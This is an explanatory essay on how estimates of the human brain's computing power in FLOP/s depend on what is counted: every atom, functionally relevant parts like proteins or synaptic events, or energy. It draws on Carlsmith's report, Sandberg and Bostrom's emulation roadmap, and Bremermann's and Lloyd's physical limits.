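# What to count when estimating the brain's computing power: atoms, working molecules or energy

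## What a brain compute estimate measures, and what it is for

A brain compute estimate is an estimate of how much computing power would be enough to do what a human brain does. Researchers usually give it in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), which engineers also use to rate supercomputers and AI chips. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based well-known forecasts of artificial intelligence on such estimates, which forecasters still use.

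Published estimates run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, a spread of 31 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Even AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey page that leaves out the most extreme figures, reports estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. A model that followed every atom would presumably need more than 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

Most of this spread comes from what each author chose to count. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists nine estimates made by multiplying the number of connections between brain cells by the rate at which signals cross them. They range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mainly because they use different numbers of connections and different signal rates. Counting proteins instead gives about 10²¹. Tracking the random behaviour of single molecules, the most detailed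 option in a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, gives 10⁴³. Disagreements over measurement therefore account for about five orders of magnitude, and the choice of what to count for up to 26 more. The nine estimates are also weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be, because they share a method. Carlsmith points out that if the method is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

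### The units and the parts

A floating point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with significant digits multiplied by a base raised to an exponent. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating point operation, or FLOP. The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Estimating the brain's computing power in FLOP/s assumes only that a computer doing enough of this arithmetic could perform the same tasks as the brain. It doesn't imply that neurons do arithmetic in this format.

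The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and roughly as many other cells. A neuron receives signals mostly on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends signals down its axon, a long fibre whose branches end in junctions, called synapses, with other neurons. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different on the two sides, which creates a voltage across the membrane. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that let particular ions through when they open. If the voltage passes a threshold, a set of channels opens, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon. At a synapse, it can release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron.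 Channels open there and push that neuron's voltage up or down, making it more or less likely to fire. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event.

Modellers often sum up the size of the push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, which is part of how the brain learns. But the pumps, channels and receptors are all proteins, so a single weight depends on a great many molecules, which contain many more atoms. The whole brain runs on roughly 20 watts.

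### Three things to count

One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to work out how much computation it would take to simulate every atom or molecule in the brain, whether or not it helps process information. This doesn't require knowing how the brain works, because the simulation leaves nothing out. However, most of the computation would go towards simulating water, fat and routine cell maintenance.

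A second basis counts only the functionally relevant parts, those that a model must include to perform the brain's tasks. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives a test for processes inside a cell: a process matters to task performance only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. The result then depends on the level of detail, meaning the smallest kind of part the model tracks. Tracking proteins gives about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and tracking synaptic events gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. These estimates are far lower than the atomic ones, but they depend on unfinished neuroscience. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the question of which biological details a faithful model needs central and unresolved, and list non-neuronal cells, particular proteins and diffusing chemical signals among the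 candidates. Research on small animals has not settled it either. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, yet the models that Zanichelli and colleagues review reproduce only specific behaviours.

The third basis is energy. The estimator divides the brain's 20 watts by the energy each operation requires, and needs no list of parts. Using the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information gives a ceiling near 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP/s. Using the much higher energy requirements of the brain's actual chemistry gives a lower ceiling. The calculation works even if neuroscientists have misunderstood the mechanism, but it needs a further argument to connect energy with useful computation, because a 20-watt light bulb uses as much power and computes nothing.

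### What "equivalent to the brain" can mean

Before choosing among these, an estimator has to say what the number is for. Carlsmith explains why with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks, and only one existing bridge does this job. If it is brick, you can count its bricks and perhaps learn that 100,000 are enough, though not how few a better design could use. If it is steel, you can still try to work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel. But you can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to until you know what the person asking wants to find out.

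Estimating the FLOP/s equivalent to a brain is like estimating how many bricks it would take to build the equivalent of a steel bridge. Carlsmith finds four things people might mean by "equivalent" here.

An estimate based on **task performance alone** is the smallest number of FLOP/s with which any system, however unlike a brain, could do the brain's cognitive tasks. Carlsmith's examples are writing code for a complex software problem within an hour of reading the description, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition in six hours. Only inputs and outputs count, so consciousness and personal identity don't matter. The minimum is very hard to estimate because it depends on how efficient the best possible algorithm is, and the brain shows only one way of doing these tasks. Paul Christiano, who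 advised the project, expected the minimum to be close to what the brain uses for at least some tasks, because he thought the brain performs them almost as efficiently as possible and uses most of its resources to do so. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim.

**Performance in a brain-like way** requires the system to also resemble the brain on the inside. This makes neuroscience directly relevant, but Carlsmith could find no principled way to decide how much resemblance is enough. For example, a model could split the work between two hemispheres as the brain does, but do everything within each hemisphere by whatever method takes the least compute, however unlike the brain's. He shows that the same problem arises for the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor that engineers understand completely, when it runs the game *Donkey Kong*. To play the game "the way the 6502 does it", a program might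 have to copy each transistor, each logic gate, or just the sums that come out of the adding circuits, and each choice would require a different number of FLOP/s.

Zanichelli and colleagues use two terms for this choice. A simulation need only match a brain's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A brain-like figure is therefore necessary for preserving a particular mind but not for just getting the work done.

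An estimate of the brain's computing power is always an estimate for a particular model of the brain. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the human brain, as represented in its architecture, at between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A second calculation, which the paper presents as equivalent, gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than 70 times the low end of the range. A coarser model than this one would give a lower figure.

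A design that exists only in principle is of little use to a forecaster. An estimate can instead concern **performance by a system that somebody could find**, either the first system human engineers will build to match the brain's performance or one that a search resembling evolution would turn up. Carlsmith prefers the human-built version for predicting when AI will arrive, but estimating it requires knowing what different training methods can produce, and with what data.

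**Analogy with computers.** The number of operations per second a brain performs depends on what counts as an operation. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, and nothing in the brain marks out either event as the unit. Carlsmith thinks it more promising to define the brain's capacity as the smallest number of FLOP/s that suffices for every useful task an arbitrarily skilled programmer could set it to do. This gives the right answer for chips, since no programmer can get more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s out of a V100. Requiring a simulation to be brain-like can greatly overstate capacity. The equivalent for a V100 could be a transistor-by-transistor simulation, which would use far more FLOP/s than the chip performs. Applying Carlsmith's definition to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming it. Talking to its owner presumably counts, but resetting the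 synapses one by one is harder to classify.

How much precision matters also depends on the use. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the computing of whole civilisations, uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, from a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, as its "brain-equivalent". It treats this as a reference unit and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind. An uncertain number is reasonable for that purpose, just as horsepower is a usable unit whatever real horses can do. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) is more vulnerable to errors. One of its two approaches projects the total capacity of AI chips and converts a share of it into a number of digital minds, meaning AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality. If the conversion rate comes from a brain compute estimate, a hundredfold error in the estimate causes a hundredfold error in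 the number of digital minds.

### Enough, required, best estimate, ceiling

Carlsmith's own question is about task performance, and the system need not be brain-like or easy to find. He looks for a number of FLOP/s that is *enough*, meaning that some system with that much computing power could do the tasks, but he does not try to find the minimum. A number is *required* if no system with less could do them. A *best estimate* is a figure its author thinks is about as likely to be too high as too low, and a *ceiling* is a figure its author argues the true value does not exceed.

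It is much easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough to do what a brain does than to show that it is required. One adequate design shows that an amount is enough, but showing that it is required means ruling out every design that uses less, including those nobody has thought of yet. This matters most for the largest estimates. A machine may need far less than 10⁴³ FLOP/s even if 10⁴³ is enough. Upper limits also need careful reading. If the brain's energy supply limits it to 10²² operations a second, it may still perform far fewer.

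### Carlsmith's four methods and his verdict

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods, giving the most weight to the mechanistic method. This method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's biological mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its task performance, which corresponds to counting functionally relevant parts. The limit method uses the brain's energy budget and the physics of erasing information. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina, and scales up the computer's FLOP/s to the whole brain.

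The communication method, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, estimates the brain's computing power from the rate at which it moves information. Christiano's rough figures put the brain's short-distance traffic at 10¹¹ bytes per second and its long-distance traffic at 10⁹. A V100 GPU moves 10¹² bytes per second within the chip and 3 × 10¹¹ off it. If the brain communicates no faster than the chip, one might guess that it also computes no faster, which would put it at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The same style of reasoning applied to memory gives an answer three or four orders of magnitude higher. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synaptic weights would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

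AI Impacts uses a different method, based on a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can search a large random network of points and links. AI Impacts treats neurons as the points, synapses as the links and each synaptic event as one step along a link. It then converts the brain's estimated search speed to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in eight supercomputers, and gets about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. AI Impacts has not investigated whether brains share that ratio.

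Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He also gives probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a model that must have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain.

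| FLOP/s needed for the neuron-and-synapse model | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| below 10¹³ | about 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | about 20% |
| above 10²¹ | about 5% |

His median here is also around 10¹⁵, but the two statements differ. The table gives a 45% chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would run the neuron-and-synapse model. The chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the tasks can be higher, because a system that doesn't model individual neurons might do them with less computation.

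These are all one person's judgements about unsettled science. Carlsmith's training is in philosophy, and he warns that his experts were not a representative sample and that his way of finding them may have favoured people sympathetic to lower numbers. He also noticed that the experts started from different assumptions, which strongly affects the answer when the evidence is this thin. Some started with simple models that have had some success and asked for evidence that anything more was necessary, while others started with the full complexity of the biology and asked for evidence that anything could be left out.

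The estimates also leave out memory and bandwidth (the rate at which data can move between memory and processors). Carlsmith assumes that both are always adequate, but in practice they often are not. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every timestep. More recently, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single recent graphics processor can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, of which the same processor has only 0.288. They name memory and the links between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

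A machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s also needs a suitable program to do anything that a brain does, and an estimate of the computing needed to run that program does not include the computing needed to create it. For example, one image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to label a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

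## Counting every atom

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kg. An estimator who doesn't want to guess which parts of it matter can start from that mass. Physics limits how many operations per second any 1.4 kg object can perform, whatever its structure, and the limits are above 10⁵⁰. The estimator can instead calculate the computing power needed to simulate every atom in the brain, which is about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

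### How fast 1.4 kg of anything can compute

The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed one of these limits in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). He conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. By "processing" he meant sending bits along channels inside the system, such as the connections between a computer's memory and its arithmetic unit.

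Bremermann argued that a computer has to represent each bit physically, for instance by the presence or absence of a certain amount of energy. The most energy it can use for this is its entire mass m, converted by Einstein's equation E = mc². To store as many bits as possible, it should divide this energy into the smallest portions it can detect. If each portion has energy ΔE, it can hold mc²/ΔE bits. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to imply that detecting a portion of this size takes at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing the number of bits by this time gives a maximum of mc²/h bits per second.

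For one kilogram, this is 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second (Bremermann's own figure is slightly higher because he rounded up). For a 1.4 kg brain it is 1.9 × 10⁵⁰.

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), notes that critics have said limits of this kind rest on a misreading of the uncertainty principle. On the correct reading, energy determines how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, not how long a measurement takes. Lloyd therefore starts from Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's theorem that a system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to reach a state fully distinguishable from its previous one. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 requires such a change, so the system can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. Setting E equal to mc² gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram, four times Bremermann's figure, and 7.6 ×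 10⁵⁰ for a brain. Adding components doesn't raise the limit, because each one then gets less energy and runs more slowly. Each operation acts on only one or a few bits, and a FLOP consists of many such operations, so the limit in FLOP/s would be lower.

Both calculations assume that all the mass is available as energy for computing. Lloyd imagines an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. It would have to turn all its matter into energy to use all the memory that physics allows. The contents would be a plasma at around a billion degrees, which is why Lloyd compares the machine to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every 10¹⁰ operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. A brain running on 20 watts would need 200 million years to use the energy that Lloyd's formula assigns to it.

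Lloyd also gives a figure for a kilogram of matter that stays intact, which contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stores one bit, and electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carry out the operations, each bit can change about 10¹⁵ times per second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers these limits. It lowers the limit for the ultimate laptop by three to nine orders of magnitude, and the limit for a computer made of nuclei that works serially to about 10³⁹ operations per second.

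### How much it costs to simulate the atoms

The following is a rough calculation, not a published estimate. The brain is mostly water, so we can approximate it as 1.4 kg of water. Eighteen grams of water contain 6 × 10²³ molecules, so 1.4 kg contains 4.7 × 10²⁵. At three atoms per molecule, this is 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms.

A molecular simulation calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and then starts again. The timestep has to be much shorter than the fastest motion in the system. In biological matter that is the vibration of hydrogen atoms against the heavier atoms they are attached to, which takes about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Simulators therefore use timesteps of around one femtosecond, or 10¹⁵ steps for each second of brain activity. If each atom costs 100 to 1,000 FLOPs per step, the total is:

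1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms × 10¹⁵ steps per second × 100 to 1,000 FLOPs = 1.4 × 10⁴³ to 1.4 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s

This is a simplified version of the simulation. Electrically charged atoms affect each other over long distances, and calculating the force between every pair would involve about 10⁵² pairs at every step. Approximations avoid most of this work, but 1,000 FLOPs is still enough for little more than an atom's near neighbours. Standard molecular simulations also fix the chemical bonds in advance, while reactions in the brain constantly break bonds and form new ones. Modelling these reactions requires quantum mechanics, which takes far more computation per atom.

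Even the version that needs less computation is far out of reach. Fugaku, a billion-dollar supercomputer, would need about 10¹⁸ years to simulate one second of brain activity, about 80 million times the age of the universe. In 2019 a German team ran one of the largest atom-level simulations so far, with about 2 × 10¹³ atoms. A brain has seven trillion times as many. In water, 2 × 10¹³ atoms would fill about 200 cubic micrometres, less than the cell body of many neurons. The simulated atoms also formed a simple fluid, with no chemical bonds or electric charges.

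The simulation also needs more operations than the brain's matter could perform, because a computer has to calculate the movements that atoms simply make. At Lloyd's limit of 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, a computer would have to weigh more than a tonne to simulate a 1.4 kg brain in real time, even if each FLOP counted as one operation.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's eleven levels

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be simulated, with atoms near the most detailed end. For eight of these levels, they estimate the computing power needed by multiplying the number of entities by the FLOPs per entity and the number of timesteps per second. From level 4 to level 10, each level tracks everything the previous one does and more.

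| Level | What the model tracks | Number of entities | FLOPs per entity per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | 100 to 1,000 (uncertain) | none given | none given | none given |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them | 10⁵ regions, 10⁷ connections | none given | none given | none given |
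| 3. Analog network population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Spikes and the changing state of synapses | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10¹⁸ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
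| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10¹⁹ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together | 10²⁰ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10²¹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | about 10²⁶ atoms, or fewer molecules | none given | 10¹³ to 10²⁰ | none given |

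The biggest jump, 13 orders of magnitude, is between levels 9 and 10. Four of those orders come from tracking more things. The other nine come from shortening the timestep from a microsecond to a femtosecond, which is needed to follow the fastest movements of individual molecules.

The roadmap's 10⁴³ is close to the atom-by-atom figure above because both calculations multiply a similar number of particles by the same number of steps. Their agreement therefore doesn't independently confirm either figure.

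Two of the smaller entries seem to be off by a factor of ten. Carlsmith points out that the 10¹⁸ for a spiking neural network seems inconsistent with the method in the other rows, and multiplying its three factors does give 10¹⁹. AI Impacts repeats the 10¹⁸ unchanged. In the electrophysiology row, the roadmap gives 10³ FLOPs per compartment per millisecond, which would come to 10²¹ FLOP/s, but then counts that amount ten times per millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom describe all of these figures as debatable order-of-magnitude estimates, so readers should expect discrepancies of about this size.

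Sandberg and Bostrom also informally polled the workshop's participants on how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus seemed to be levels 4 to 6, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although mature emulations could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. The roadmap mentions nobody who thought level 10 would be necessary. Carlsmith warns that strong selection effects probably influenced who attended, and people who think emulation is hopeless were presumably less likely to go. Still, the top of the consensus range is 18 orders of magnitude below the figure for single molecules.

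According to Carlsmith, Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project to simulate brain tissue in biological detail, said in a 2018 video that a "real-time molecular simulation of the human brain" would need about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. This is more than 13 orders of magnitude below Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for single molecules, so the two can't be for the same kind of simulation. Divided among 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms, Markram's figure is about 3,000 FLOPs per atom per second, whereas femtosecond timesteps would require at least 10¹⁷. He must have meant a coarser simulation, and his figure is close to the 10³⁰ for level 9, which tracks where protein complexes are but not the movement of every molecule. "Molecular" can mean either, so it helps to know the timesteps before comparing two such estimates.

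### Why someone might want every atom

An atom-level model includes every biological detail, so its builders don't have to decide which ones matter. Sandberg and Bostrom think a full quantum simulation of every particle would plausibly be enough even if theories that link the mind to quantum effects are correct. They also argue that finer levels require less understanding. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, while nobody knows how to write down what most brain regions compute.

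Leaving something out matters most in emulation. Somebody who wants to preserve a particular person can't risk finding out afterwards that the model lacks something important, and a model that worked at the level of atoms would be the least likely to. A very detailed model could also show which details are unnecessary. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution and simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. They expect that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because the first builders won't yet know what they can leave out.

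Whether a model of the brain needs this much detail depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A system has scale separation if its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details at small scales. A laser contains a huge number of atoms interacting with light, but a model can predict its behaviour accurately by tracking only the strength of the different patterns of light in it. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because large and small movements keep affecting each other. As some evidence that small events in the brain can have large effects, Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed.

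A neuron is enormous compared with an atom, and there are good reasons to expect scale separation somewhere between the two. At body temperature, molecules collide so often that a tiny error in their starting positions makes a simulation diverge from the real system within picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Even an excellent atom-level model would therefore not do exactly what the original brain would have done. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this and only ask an emulation to stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original, given the same noise. A model can meet that standard without following individual atoms if it gets their average effects and the size of the random variation right, which a much coarser model might also manage.

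An atom-level simulation would also be very hard to start, because it requires data on where everything is. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 31 bytes for the type, position, velocity and state of each molecule, which adds up to about 3 × 10²⁶ bytes. They suspect the main obstacle to a quantum-level simulation may be how precisely anyone can scan a brain, rather than computing power.

### The bucket of water

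The same calculations give the same results for a bucket containing 1.4 kg of water. Bremermann's limit is 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, Lloyd's is 7.6 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and simulating the atoms takes 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The atom count above was in fact a count for water. The figures are also roughly the same for a human liver, which weighs about as much as a brain, and for a brain an hour after death. They are several times higher for a leg, because it weighs more.

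None of this contradicts Bremermann or Lloyd, who both emphasise that their limits don't depend on a computer's design. But a measure of the brain's computing power should change when the brain dies, and these figures don't. The atom count measures how much computation it would take to simulate the brain's matter.

The physics in the bucket of water may amount to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, but nobody can use it to calculate anything else. Carlsmith's definition of capacity counts only useful tasks, so by that definition the bucket's capacity is close to zero.

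If an emulation had to follow every molecule in the brain, the estimate of 10⁴³ would be about right, even though a bucket of water would take as much computing to simulate. But the estimate doesn't measure how much thinking the brain does.

### Is a safe ceiling still useful?

Someone could accept the objection and still treat the number as an upper limit, arguing that matching the brain can't take more than 10⁴³ or 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, even if nobody knows how much it actually takes.

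This ceiling may be too low, because the simulation behind it leaves out quantum effects and chemical reactions. If quantum effects matter for thinking, an ordinary computer might need far more FLOP/s, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't give a figure for simulating the brain at the quantum level. The limits from mass apply to quantum systems too, but they cap the number of operations the brain itself performs, and an ordinary computer can need a very large number of operations to imitate a single quantum one.

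If the brain doesn't rely on any such effects, the ceiling holds, but it is useful only if it rules something out. Physical limits can sometimes do this. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2003 estimate of the brain's memory at 10⁸⁴³² bits, and they point out that this is far more information than physics allows an object of that size to contain. But none of the estimates of processing power that they and Carlsmith collect is above 10⁴³ FLOP/s, so a ceiling there rules out none of them. The ceiling from the brain's energy supply, which also needs no list of parts, is at least 21 orders of magnitude lower.

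Bremermann applied his limit to chess, where a loose ceiling is enough. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves. A computer the size of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process only about 10⁹³ bits, so no computer on Earth will ever play chess by checking every sequence. Likewise, a brain limited to 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second could process fewer than 10⁶⁰ bits in 80 years, so human players must be using shortcuts. An error of ten orders of magnitude in the limit wouldn't change either conclusion. But a ceiling of 10⁴³ FLOP/s is too high to help an AI forecaster decide whether 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough or 10¹⁸ is needed.

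The atomic ceiling can mislead a forecaster who treats it as one end of a range. The midpoint between 10¹⁵ and 10⁴³ on a logarithmic scale is 10²⁹. Replacing the atomic ceiling with Lloyd's limit would move the midpoint to about 10³³, a ten-thousandfold increase, even though the forecaster would have learned nothing new about the brain.

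## Counting only the molecules and cells that process information

To get a figure that is higher for a brain than for a bucket of water, an estimator has to leave out the matter that does no information processing. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a kind of part, such as a protein or a synapse.
2. Count how many of them the brain has.
3. Decide how many times per second a model would need to update each one.
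4. Decide how many FLOPs each update takes.
5. Multiply the three numbers.

The multiplication works as it did for atoms, but choosing which part to count is harder. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019), Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, does not believe that any one description of the brain's computations is privileged. Anyone making an estimate therefore has to argue for a choice, and authors have argued for very different ones.

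### Proteins, microtubules, chemical steps and synaptic events

In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard suggested counting proteins, instead of neurons, as the brain's processors. The idea has some merit, since a neuron's channels, pumps and receptors are all proteins. In the passage that Carlsmith quotes, Thagard puts their number at "a billion times 100 billion, or 10¹⁷", but the correct product is 10²⁰.

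The slip matters for the result, which Carlsmith lists as 10²¹ calculations per second. That total works out to ten calculations per second for each protein if there are 10²⁰ proteins, or 10,000 if there are 10¹⁷. If Thagard used the smaller count to reach 10²¹, correcting it would raise his estimate to 10²⁴.

A bigger problem is that the ability to change shape doesn't make a protein a processor. Many proteins support the cell's structure, clear its waste or break down sugar for energy, and affect its signals only by keeping it alive. Thagard himself concedes that it may not be legitimate to count each protein as a processor.

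Jack Tuszynski's 2006 estimate is based on microtubules, the stiff tubes that support a cell and act as tracks for moving cargo around it. They are made of paired units of the protein tubulin. Tuszynski gives each pair four possible arrangements of its protein tails, at least four states for an electron hopping between two places inside it, and at least two states connected with a reaction that releases energy. These multiply to at least 32 states per pair, and his total for the brain is 10²¹ FLOP/s. But a count of possible states only shows how much a structure could store, and doesn't show that neurons write to it or read from it. Carlsmith leaves microtubules out of his estimate, partly for lack of time and partly because he had the impression that they aren't prominent in the field.

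Upinder Bhalla, a neuroscientist who models the chemistry inside synapses, suggested in 2014 that chemical reactions in a neuron perform about 10⁶ computations per second. For 10¹¹ neurons, this comes to 10¹⁷ per second, which is 10,000 times lower than Thagard's figure of 10²¹. Someone can therefore believe that the brain computes with molecules without accepting a figure close to Thagard's.

The most common choice is to count synaptic events. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. The case for counting them is that spikes are the main way neurons influence each other, so a model that reproduces the spikes should reproduce most of the brain's behaviour. The main objection is that a neuron may do a lot of processing between receiving spikes and sending its own.

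| Part or event | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins (Thagard) | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ |
| Microtubule states (Tuszynski) | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ |
| Chemical steps (Bhalla) | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Synaptic events | 100 to 10,000 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |

Not all of these operations are FLOPs. If modelling one of Bhalla's chemical computations took 100 FLOPs, for example, his figure would become 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Thagard's and Tuszynski's figures match, but this doesn't confirm either one, because they counted different things. If both were right, their figures would have to be added together.

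### How to tell whether a part matters

By Carlsmith's test, a process inside a cell matters only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. In practice, nobody can check this for every process, so estimators rely on indirect evidence.

Even a part that clearly matters may take very few FLOPs to model. For example, locusts jump away from objects that are about to hit them. Neuroscientists think that voltages in the dendrites and cell body of one of the neurons responsible compute a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. The locust depends on that biophysics, but a model could replace it with a few arithmetic operations.

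**Speed.** A process can't contribute to a task if it takes longer than the task does. Even when a cell starts copying a gene within minutes, which biologists call "rapid", that is too slow to help recognise a face. Growing new neurons and synapses is slower still. An adult human brain seems to add hundreds of neurons a day at most, and one study of mice found that only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks.

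Many tasks last long enough for slow processes to matter. A Putnam exam takes six hours, and learning a language takes months. But slow processes should take little compute to model. If each of 10¹⁵ synapses had a chemical variable that changed once a minute, modeling those variables would take only 1.7 × 10¹³ updates per second.

This argument fails if a slow change has a fast cause. Some synapses get stronger or weaker depending on whether a spike arrives just before or just after the receiving neuron fires. Bhalla notes that this requires distinguishing times a few milliseconds apart. The change in strength can last much longer, but a model that updated once a minute would miss its cause. Eve Marder, who studies the neurons that control the stomach in crustaceans, told Carlsmith that fast and slow processes interact, and that neuroscientists separate them partly because of the limits of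 their experiments and models. Adam Marblestone, one of Carlsmith's advisers, suggested that there might be enough slow processes to add up to a lot of computation.

Molecules at body temperature constantly jostle each other, and a detail that the jostling wipes out can't carry a signal. This noise also limits the precision a model needs. The neuroscientist Christof Koch doubts that variables such as a neuron's voltage have more than about 100 distinguishable levels, which a computer can represent with 6 or 7 bits.

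Electric fields illustrate the argument. Active neurons create weak fields that change the voltage of their neighbours by less than half a millivolt, whereas a resting neuron typically needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire. These fields can still influence when neurons fire in a dish, but in a living brain, where each neuron constantly receives other inputs, noise may mask the effect.

However, a signal too weak to survive noise by itself may survive when neurons combine many copies of it. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds in when a sound reaches its two ears, even though a single spike lasts about a millisecond. Noise is therefore a better reason to ignore a part's exact state than to leave the part out of the count.

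Several experts suggested to Carlsmith that noise should also limit how much computation the brain can do, but he couldn't work out how to calculate the limit. One difficulty is that a small number of reliable bits can require a huge amount of computation. RSA-240, a 240-digit number that mathematicians set as a factoring challenge, takes only about 800 bits to write down. Finding its two prime factors took the equivalent of one processor core running for 900 years. A neuron receives perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second, but counting the bits that go in and out doesn't by itself show that the computation in between is simple.

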